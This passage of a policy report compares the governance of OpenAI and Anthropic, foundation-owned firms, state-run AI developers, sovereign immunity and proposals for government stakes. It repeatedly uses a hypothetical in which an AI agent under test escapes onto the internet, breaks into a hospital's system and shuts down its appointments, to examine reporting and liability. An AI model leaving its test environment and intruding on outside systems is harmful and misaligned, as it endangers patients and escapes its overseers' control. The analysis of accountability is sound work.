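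If OpenAI's agent broke into the hospital, the committee could keep the agent off the market, but only if it learned of the break-in. The undertakings give the hospital no rights. The committee already had these powers at the time of the Medicare breach, and the Australian government still heard about the breach late.

### Why the attorneys general had a say

A charity's directors hold its property for a stated purpose. Because the charity has no owners to keep them accountable and its beneficiaries may be the whole public, the state attorney general enforces that purpose on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California, so the attorneys general of both states had this power.

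The nonprofit's most valuable property was its control of the company. If its directors had given up that control for too little, or had let the company drop the mission, they would have misused charitable property. Either attorney general could then have asked a court to stop them, and would not have needed to own shares or find an injured person to sue. If OpenAI had started as a PBC, only shareholders with a large enough stake could have sued over the balancing duty. Anthropic has never been a charity, so its trust did not need an attorney general's approval.

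Officials may use this power for ends that have little to do with the charity's mission. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company. Local people feared job losses, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a court order that stopped the sale. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that his intervention cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. An attorney general could face similar local pressure to let an AI developer grow.

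The state's leverage is also strongest when a company wants its consent, and may weaken afterwards. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. But that request would give the attorneys general a second chance to bargain.

Elon Musk, a private donor who had given about $38 million in OpenAI's early years, sued to enforce the same charitable purpose. He accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict left the restructuring in place but did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

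### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which its trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes its design. The trust was to choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

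By the time Anthropic listed, the trust's one Class T share entitled it to elect and remove a majority of the board. The share has no claim on profits and no vote on other matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees then in office: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

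Accounts differ on whether the trust can block the company's decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says it can block important ones. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. On this evidence, the trust can object to such actions in advance, but it can stop a decision only through the directors it has chosen.

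The trust can also weaken itself by being slow to fill board seats. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months, his side would have won a vote that split the board along those lines, although the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the directors.

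Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, which supports his complaint. In the trust's defence, its job is to pick directors, not to judge test results, and experience of public institutions may help trustees choose well. But trustees who cannot assess a safety dispute will have trouble telling whether their directors are handling it well.

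### The founders' share

Just before the listing, Anthropic issued one Class F share to a company that its seven founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. It was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders and gave them extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

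The founders keep these votes however few ordinary shares they own. The seven each have about 240 million, or about 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that there are about 17 billion shares and that the founders own roughly a tenth of them. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general votes. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta, by contrast, depends on his keeping a large block of shares.

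Two rules limit the founders' control. If a majority of them cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shares, which the public can buy. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes do too, and the proposal passes. The share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company.

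Ordinary shareholders would then decide the elections that the founders decide now. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* carries a Reuters report that the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election each year. The trust would still elect the majority, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to in effect run the company from then on.

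### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe for an experimental structure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treated this power as a serious flaw and argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

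But loops found no such override in the charter of September 2026. That charter required the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders, to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock. Both accounts can be right, because the trust also has a separate agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The charter could protect the trust's share while the agreement let shareholders change the trust that owned it.

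Under the registration statement, this power shifts towards people inside the company. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors cannot do so alone. Anthropic warns that holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". Fortune's description therefore fits the company better before its listing than after it.

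Since the trust's main power is to choose directors, the staff could in effect settle the dispute if the founders opposed an appointment. It is uncertain whether they would protect the mission. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they would know more than outside investors about a disputed model. But many also own a lot of stock, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's founders wanted to release a model and the directors chosen by the trust did not, the deciding votes might belong to staff who would profit from the release.

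Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to another holder. Reuters reported that the company's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Their only remaining constraint would be the balancing duty, which has a wide safe harbour.

The powers at the two companies compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who elects the directors? | The foundation elects all of them | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share decides the rest |
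| Who can remove them? | The foundation, at any time | The trust can remove those it elects |
| Who can stop a release? | Management, the board or the foundation's safety committee | Management or the board |
| Who can change the structure? | The company and the foundation, within their undertakings to two states | Founders and staff together can overrule the trust |
| Which outsiders can enforce the mission? | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock, but only the balancing duty |
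| What can outsiders see? | The undertakings and the foundation's tax returns | Audited accounts, major contracts, share classes and executives' share sales |

The public has a stronger legal claim under OpenAI's structure but gets far more information under Anthropic's. OpenAI's foundation has wider formal powers than Anthropic's trustees, but the trustees have no money at stake and do not sit on Anthropic's board.

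### What the listing changed

The listing made much financial information public. Anthropic's amended filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also reports commitments to spend $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

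The 33 exhibits to the first filing included contracts that Anthropic had never had to publish. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12% and let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offered to finance some of the payments for that equipment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom then also bought about $1 billion of shares.

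These contracts affect safety more than one would expect from the voting rules alone. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, so they cannot replace the board if it pauses a model. But a pause would reduce revenue, which could make Google's money harder to get just as payments for computing came due. The trust and the founders' share protect directors from investors' votes, but not from pressure by lenders and suppliers. Outsiders can now at least see where that pressure would come from.

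Executives' trades also became public, because officers of a listed company must report them within two business days. On 27 November, eight days after trading began, the finance chief, Krishna Rao, exercised options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them for about $75 million (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). Such sales are common, but similar ones shortly before bad news about a model would give investigators a lead.

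The filings were less revealing about safety. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment, which means making models pursue the aims people intend, mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. But he also learned from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic had to explain that plan to investors because its profits depend on it, and the public has at least as much reason to know about it.

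Ordinary shareholders gained much more information than power. They can sell on an exchange, and they need a much smaller stake than before to sue over the balancing duty. They have one vote per share, but together they cannot outvote the founders. As a controlled company, Anthropic does not have to follow the Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, sits on its nominating committee.

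Until the listing, holders of preferred shares, mainly investment funds, elected one of the seven directors. Outside investors as a group have lost that power, because the founders' share now decides every seat that the trust does not fill. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked shareholders to approve the new structure. In this case, going public brought the stricter disclosure duty that reformers want for private developers, but it came with less investor control.

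### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark and Germany

Foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe for more than a century. In Denmark they control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the drug maker's votes with 28% of its capital. The German engineering company Bosch has an arrangement closer to Anthropic's. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch but has no votes, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes with almost no capital.

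Companies owned by foundations seem to last at least as long as others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues, compared Danish companies and found that those with foundation owners borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Earlier studies generally found that their profits were similar to those of comparable companies. It seems a company can be well run without profit-seeking owners.

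In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen examined how separate Danish foundations were from the companies they owned, using measures such as whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies performed better when the foundation kept more distance, perhaps because its directors could then judge managers as an owner would. On this evidence, the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a defect even commercially.

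This research measured profit, debt and survival rather than safety, and a company can do well on all three while harming outsiders. The comparison may also overstate the benefits of foundation ownership, because a founder is more likely to endow a foundation with a healthy company than with a failing one. Danish foundations were also never the main protection against dangerous products. Novo Nordisk, for example, cannot sell a drug until medicines regulators approve it, whoever owns the company.

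A foundation may also use its control to make a company change faster. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation decided that Novo Nordisk was changing too slowly as it lost ground to a rival in obesity drugs. The company's chairman and six other directors left after failing to agree with the foundation on a new board, and the foundation's chairman took over. Other shareholders could complain but could not block the changes.

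The evidence on founders' control has similar gaps. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. The difference may arise because founders with the most promising companies can demand extra votes. Even if founders' control caused the difference, investors' returns are weak evidence of how the companies affected anyone else.

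### Insulation and accountability

The case for insulating an AI developer's board from investors starts from the fact that holding back a dangerous model loses revenue immediately, while the benefit may never be visible. Rivals may take the customers, and if the decision prevents a disaster, the directors look as if they gave up money for nothing. Investors who can replace the board are likely to do so before anyone can prove it right, whereas a trust or foundation can wait.

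Many investors also have reasons to want caution, which weakens this argument. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from an AI catastrophe than it could gain from one developer's early release. But clients often compare fund managers with their competitors over a year or two, and a manager who sacrificed returns to prevent an unlikely disaster would probably compare badly. Large diversified shareholders might therefore support a safety rule that covered every developer but still punish a developer that slowed down alone.

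Critics of insulation answer that taking power from investors doesn't give it to the public. Trustees who elect their own successors may become complacent or too close to the managers they oversee, and no outsider can vote them out. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research but leaves judgments about safety and acceptable use to a small group. The founders describe themselves in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and no one outside the company can replace them if they are wrong.

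The objection is stronger against Anthropic than against OpenAI. Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust's terms, but the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit, cannot. At OpenAI, two elected officials can act if the foundation neglects its mission, although they have little technical expertise and many other duties. Anthropic would be easier to hold to account if it published the trust's full terms and required the trustees to report each year on how they had used their powers, including how long any seat was vacant.

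In Denmark, investors cannot remove a foundation that owns a company, but the Danish Business Authority supervises it. The authority can remove foundation directors who neglect their duties, and a foundation needs official approval to change its charter. Delaware could apply similar supervision to any trust that controls a frontier developer. The supervisor could force a trust to fill an empty seat or explain why it had ignored a warning. It could not judge whether a model was safe to release, because under the Danish system, as under charity law, the supervisor checks whether directors follow their stated purpose but leaves them to decide what that purpose requires.

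## Government agencies, state-owned companies and state shareholders

Denmark can supervise the foundations that own Danish companies because the supervisor is independent of both. When a government trains AI models itself, or owns a company that does, it may have to supervise its own work. It may also claim immunity from lawsuits, keep its records secret and appoint the people in charge without investor approval. How much of this applies depends on how the state is involved.

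### Five kinds of state involvement

An agency or military unit is part of the government. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had built a language model from intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. A unit like this has no charter, shares or directors, so company law, securities law and listing standards do not apply to it. Its commander answers to superiors and ministers, and most of its work is secret.

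A public laboratory or university has its own legal basis and some independence from ministers. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council funds TAIDE, which adapts American open models to traditional Chinese. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is also in this group because it is the research arm of a government council, although people often mistake it for a state-owned company. These bodies usually have governing boards, but they have no shareholders who could vote out or sue the board members.

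Public bodies can also be open about their models without securities law requiring it. The Swiss universities published the code for their Apertus model, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the recipe for its training data, which is far more than Alphabet or Meta tells investors about its leading models. The universities could do this because they had no trade secrets to protect and the model was well behind the frontier.

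A wholly state-owned company has shares and directors, but the state is the only shareholder. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain as a wholly owned company in May 2025. Humain's directors have duties under company law, but the only shareholder that could enforce them is the owner that appointed the directors. Humain's ALLaM model began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which also enforces the kingdom's data protection law. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, the fund and the authority. In October 2025 the oil company Aramco, which is listed but mostly state-owned, agreed in outline to buy a significant minority stake in Humain. That would give Aramco's public shareholders a tiny indirect interest in Humain.

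A listed state-owned company has a government as majority owner alongside other investors. China Telecom, the developer of TeleChat, publishes audited accounts and has independent directors, as the exchanges in Hong Kong and Shanghai require. Its investors are therefore better informed than OpenAI's would-be investors, but they have very little power. A wholly state-owned parent holds more than 60% of the shares, and Chinese company law provides for the Communist Party's organisation inside a state-owned company to discuss major business decisions. China Telecom was also listed in New York until 2021, when the exchange removed it to comply with an order by President Trump against companies he linked to the Chinese military. Although this was not its purpose, the order ended a source of public information about a state developer.

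The fifth kind is a private company in which a state holds a minority stake. The French public investment bank Bpifrance has invested in Mistral, France's leading developer. State funds from Singapore and Qatar have bought shares in Anthropic, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, has bought into OpenAI. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash 2026) reports that India's government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. The same company rules still apply after a government buys a few per cent. The worry is how the government will treat a company it partly owns.

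| Kind | Company law | Regular reports to investors | Who could sue its leaders for poor oversight, as a shareholder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency or military unit | No | No | Nobody |
| Public laboratory or university | Usually its own statute instead | No | Nobody |
| Wholly state-owned company | Yes | Only if it sells bonds to the public | The state |
| Listed state-owned company | Yes | Yes | The state and, in principle, other investors |
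| Private company with a minority state stake | Yes | Same as without the state | Any shareholder who meets the usual conditions |

### Foreign states in American courts

Sovereign immunity is the rule that a court may not judge a state without its consent. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 governs immunity in civil suits against foreign states. Foreign states are presumed immune under the Act, and even a plaintiff with strong evidence cannot sue unless the case fits one of its listed exceptions.

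The Act protects a state's ministries and armed forces, its regions, and its "agencies and instrumentalities". An instrumentality is a separate legal body that is either an organ of the state or majority-owned by the state. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the state must own the majority directly, so a company whose shares belong to a state-owned parent does not qualify through ownership.

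As a result, immunity is strongest for the AI developers that company rules apply to least. China Telecom's listed company has a state-owned parent, so an American court would probably treat it like any other business unless it could show that it was an organ of the state. The same might be true of Humain, which sits below the Saudi fund. ETH Zurich and the Technology Innovation Institute have a better claim to be organs of the state, and a military unit counts as the state itself.

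The most important exception covers commercial activity. A foreign state loses its immunity if the suit is based on any of the following:

1. a commercial activity that the state carries on in the United States;
2. an act in the United States in connection with its commercial activity elsewhere;
3. an act abroad, in connection with its commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

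Whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that bonds Argentina had issued to stabilize its currency were commercial despite their governmental aim, because private companies issue bonds too. It also held that Argentina's failure to pay in New York was a direct effect in the United States.

Courts then ask which act the suit is based on. Scott Nelson, an American engineer, took a job at a Saudi state hospital and said that the authorities jailed and tortured him after he reported safety faults there. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that Saudi Arabia was immune because, although hiring him was a commercial act, his suit was based on what the police did, and only a state has police powers.

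State investors cannot rely on immunity for commercial activity. In 2023 a federal judge in California ordered the Saudi fund to hand over documents in a dispute about LIV Golf, a tournament series it had financed, because its role in the venture was commercial.

### The hospital and a foreign laboratory

Suppose that the developer in the hospital case is a public laboratory abroad and the hospital is in Ohio. The laboratory plans to sell access to its agent. During a test on servers in the laboratory's own country, the agent gets onto the internet, enters the hospital's system and shuts down its appointments.

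None of the American rules on reporting to investors applies to the laboratory. Its own country may require it to report an incident, but probably only if it is the victim. Since April 2025, for example, Swiss universities have had to report serious cyberattacks on their systems to the national cyber security office within 24 hours. This is much faster than annual reporting but, like the SEC's cyber rule, the Swiss rule doesn't cover incidents in which the reporting organization isn't the victim.

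If the hospital does find out, it would try the third branch of the commercial exception. Private companies test software for sale every day, so the laboratory has a weak claim that its testing was a governmental act. The shutdown followed immediately from the agent's actions, which helps to show that the effect was direct. The hospital might well overcome immunity on these facts. Its chances would be worse if the laboratory gave its models away for research, as the Swiss universities do, because a judge could doubt that the activity was commercial.

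A victim's chances in court would be much worse if an intelligence service had trained the agent. Elliott Broidy, an American businessman, accused Qatar of hacking his emails to discredit him. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that Qatar was immune because spying on a critic is not commercial activity. An accident would raise a slightly different question, but the service would argue that developing a cyber tool was sovereign work from the start.

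Another exception to immunity covers injuries and damage in the United States, but an appeals court in Washington held in 2017 that the whole wrong must happen there. An Ethiopian-born American had sued Ethiopia for infecting his home computer with spyware. The computer was in Maryland, but the people who sent and controlled the spyware were abroad. An agent that broke into an Ohio hospital's computers from servers overseas would raise the same problem. The High Court in London read Britain's statute more broadly in 2022, when it let the satirist Ghanem al-Masarir sue Saudi Arabia over the hacking of his phones in Britain.

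Winning the case would not guarantee payment either. With some exceptions, the hospital could seize only property in the United States that the foreign state used for commercial activity, and a laboratory may have none. Most hospitals would do better to ask the State Department to complain.

### The hospital and a domestic agency

Reporting rules reach an American agency more easily in some ways. Suppose a civilian federal agency trained the agent. It would have no investors to inform of the break-in, but federal law requires agencies to report security incidents to the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, and to report major ones to Congress within seven days. The statute defines an incident as an event that unlawfully endangers "information or an information system", or that breaks the law or security policies. Unlike the SEC's definition, this one isn't limited to the organisation's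 own systems. White House guidance also judges whether an incident is major partly by the likely harm to public health and safety, so a break-in can count as major even if the agency itself suffers no loss.

On paper, this is better than anything a listed company is required to do. But the statute is meant to protect the government's own information, and an agency's lawyers could argue that it doesn't cover an intrusion into someone else's computers. The statute also creates no clear duty to tell the hospital. CISA might do so, or it might leave the matter to the agency.

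The hospital would sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, in which the United States agreed to pay for much of the harm its employees negligently cause. Before suing, the hospital must file a claim with the agency within two years. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The largest obstacle is that the government kept its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgment, such as how to balance the cost of a test against safety.

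An agency has no such discretion when a rule specifies exactly what it must do. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed the product without the test data their own rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim continue. By the same logic, the hospital's case would be much stronger if agency staff had ignored a written rule to disconnect the test machines from the internet. An agency with no such rule would be safer from lawsuits, which gives agencies a reason not to write one.

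Much of this disappears if the developer is a military or intelligence body. Reports about its systems go through classified channels. The main federal law against hacking exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work, though an accidental break-in may not have been authorised. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this state secrets privilege in 1953, when the widows of three engineers killed in a military plane crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and, as far as the families could tell, contained no secrets that needed protection.

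### Duties that come with public ownership

Public bodies also have duties that private developers do not. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, without owning a share or giving a reason. The agency can withhold classified material and some internal advice, and replies often take far longer than the 20 working days the law allows. A journalist also has to suspect that relevant records exist before asking for them. Even so, a journalist can use the Act to request "all incidents in which a model left its test environment" from a civilian agency, but not from OpenAI.

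Public auditors have a wider job than company auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can examine whether a programme is well run and safe, whereas a company's auditor mostly checks the accounts. Most federal agencies also have an inspector general who can investigate without waiting for a complaint.

Whistleblower law gives the clearest advantage. Most federal employees are protected when they reasonably report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The engineer who said only that the agent was dangerous probably had no protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, but probably would in a federal agency. The engineer could even call the hospital, unless a law required the information to be kept secret. Staff of the main intelligence agencies have narrower reporting channels.

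These duties shrink quickly as the state's share falls. Britain's freedom of information law covers companies that public bodies wholly own, so selling a small stake to a private investor can remove a company from the law's coverage. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1995 that the passenger railway Amtrak had to respect free speech like any part of government, because Congress had created it for public aims and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its board. If a government bought 5% of an existing developer, the company would not become a public body or take on these duties.

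### The Chinese state as investor, regulator and buyer

The Chinese government owns less of the country's private AI companies than many people assume. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examined the 15 companies that the science ministry named as "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019, and found that state ownership averaged 6.17% as of 16 December 2024. Ten of the 15, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, had no state ownership.

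The figures varied widely around the average. The other five were the surveillance camera maker Hikvision at 41.6%, the facial recognition company Yitu at 23.72%, the insurer Ping An at 13.43%, the speech recognition company iFlytek at 13.25%, and the security company Qihoo 360 at 0.56%.

The paper is careless with some of these figures. It says the state owns equity in only three of the companies, but its table lists five. It calls Hikvision majority state-owned, although the state's stake is 41.6%. It also describes the state as a non-controlling shareholder in iFlytek and Ping An, while a footnote says state-backed shareholders control both. The broad finding still holds, because the table shows no state equity in ten companies. But the sample excludes China Telecom and the other state-owned operators, so it cannot show how much of Chinese AI the state owns overall.

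According to Cheng and Lim, the state gets its influence mainly in other ways. China Mobile, a state-owned operator, bought a stake in iFlytek and received a seat on the board and another on a new strategy committee. It also promised not to raise its stake without the controlling shareholders' consent. At Ping An, the head of a Shenzhen state investment company sits on the committee that advises on strategy and large investments. In its 2024 report, Ping An said it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions.

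"Golden shares" are even smaller stakes, about 1% of a company, that give a state body special rights, often a board seat or a veto over major investments and senior appointments. A fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of generative AI, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. The ownership figures in the table cover only parent companies, so a company listed with no state ownership can have a subsidiary in which a state body holds a veto.

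The Chinese state also has personal ties to the leaders of companies in which it owns no stake. Robin Li of Baidu and Pony Ma of Tencent have held seats in national political bodies and used those seats to propose rules that would suit their companies. An earlier study cited in the paper found that only five founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal tie to the party or state.

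As a regulator, the Chinese state often encourages AI companies more than it restrains them. Local officials win promotion partly by developing their area's economy, and they compete for AI companies with subsidies and loose enforcement. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national rules on who would be liable for an accident. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there, and one hit a pedestrian that year.

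The state is a strict buyer, at least about its own data. A railway police contract required Yitu to hand over its custom source code and return all the data. Under Huawei's cloud contract with the Sichuan provincial government, failing to report a major security incident promptly is a fundamental breach. Huawei would then have to refund everything it had received and pay a further 20% of the contract's value. This duty to report is firmer than any owed to American investors, but Huawei owes it only to the government, so a hospital outside the contract would not be told.

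Cheng and Lim conclude that the state steers these companies while boards keep their powers of governance and founders mostly run the business. This fairly describes formal powers in most of the sample, but it is less convincing about who decides in practice. They say that companies adjust to political expectations without waiting for instructions, and officials never need to overrule a board that correctly guesses what they want. The evidence also comes from contracts, company filings and a few interviews, which they acknowledge cannot capture every channel of influence. Cheng and Lim do show that a small shareholding is a poor measure of a state's influence.

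The Chinese state may soon hold part of DeepSeek too. In mid-2026 its national AI fund, which started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), was reportedly close to investing in the company. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in The Wire China that the aim was to build up a domestic supply chain by fitting DeepSeek's products to Chinese chips. If she is right, the government wants the stake for industrial policy and would have to weigh safety against that goal.

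### American proposals for public stakes

In June 2026, public ownership of AI companies gained support from both ends of American politics. President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He described this as making the public a partner in the industry's wealth, but did not say how large the stakes would be or who would vote the shares.

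On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. He wants the government to gain votes in these companies as well as a share of their wealth. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI first. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the sovereign wealth fund holding the shares could neither sell them nor bail the companies out.

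A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would run the AI sovereign wealth fund proposed by Sen. Bernie Sanders. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, says the fund would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. It also estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, just over $1,000 for each American.

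Both promises face practical difficulties. The payments would have to come from the companies' dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, and Alphabet and Meta pay dividends of well under 1% of their market value. The voting power is uncertain because of how founders have structured their companies. Anthropic's ordinary shares carry 49.9% of the general votes, so half of those shares would carry about a quarter. Unless the law also rewrote the company's charter, the founders could still outvote the commission, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still choose most of the directors.

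OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders in June and told him that he wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50%, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which would have been worth about $43 billion at the June valuation, in the hope that other developers would give up similar stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

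The timing drew suspicion. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the report came days after the US government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The White House was still deciding when the company could release its strongest models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favour. But Altman had first raised the idea in early 2025, well before the delay.

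Supporters of government shareholding point to Intel. In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker by converting grants under an existing law into shares at $20.47 each. By July 2026 the share price had risen by nearly 400%, giving the public a large profit on paper. But the stake gives the government almost no say in what Intel does, because the government agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters.

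The AI proposals seem to have achieved little so far. Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it. OpenAI's talks do not appear to have produced a deal.

### Whether governments regulate their own companies less firmly

The main argument against these stakes is that a government will hesitate to act against a company whose shares it holds. Zhang applies this argument to safety, competition and content. Kalash adds that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once, and suspects that giving up a small stake might cost a company less than strict regulation. The summary of Zuckerman (2026) in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* likewise suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may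 be looking for insurance against regulation.

A 5% stake would add only modestly to the federal government's financial interest in a company's success, because the government already collects $21 in corporate tax on each $100 of taxable profit. As a shareholder, it would also have a claim on 5% of the remaining $79, or about $4, which would raise its interest in the company's profits from 21% to about 25%. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the stake would lose about $4 billion on paper, less than a thousandth of what the government collects in a year.

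A government stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's success over its rivals'. When a customer leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, the government collects the same tax on the profit, but its stake in OpenAI loses value. Officials would have a reason to treat OpenAI's rivals more harshly. Equal stakes in every developer would remove that bias, which is one reason to include the other laboratories.

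Under Sanders's plan, the government's total interest in each $100 of profit would be about $60. Households would receive payments tied to share prices, so a safety rule that cut the fund's value by a tenth would eventually cost each American about $100 a year. Sanders expects the commission to stop harmful projects, and it would have the standing to try. But voters who favor caution in general might object when it reduces their payments.

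Evidence from other industries supports the worry about bodies that governments run themselves. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental and drinking water rules more often and were less likely to be penalized, partly because a fine on a public body only moves money between public budgets and partly because a public body can fight back politically. Many of these bodies were local and poorly funded, so the results may not apply to a national AI laboratory, and are even less likely to apply to a rich company in which the state holds a minority stake.

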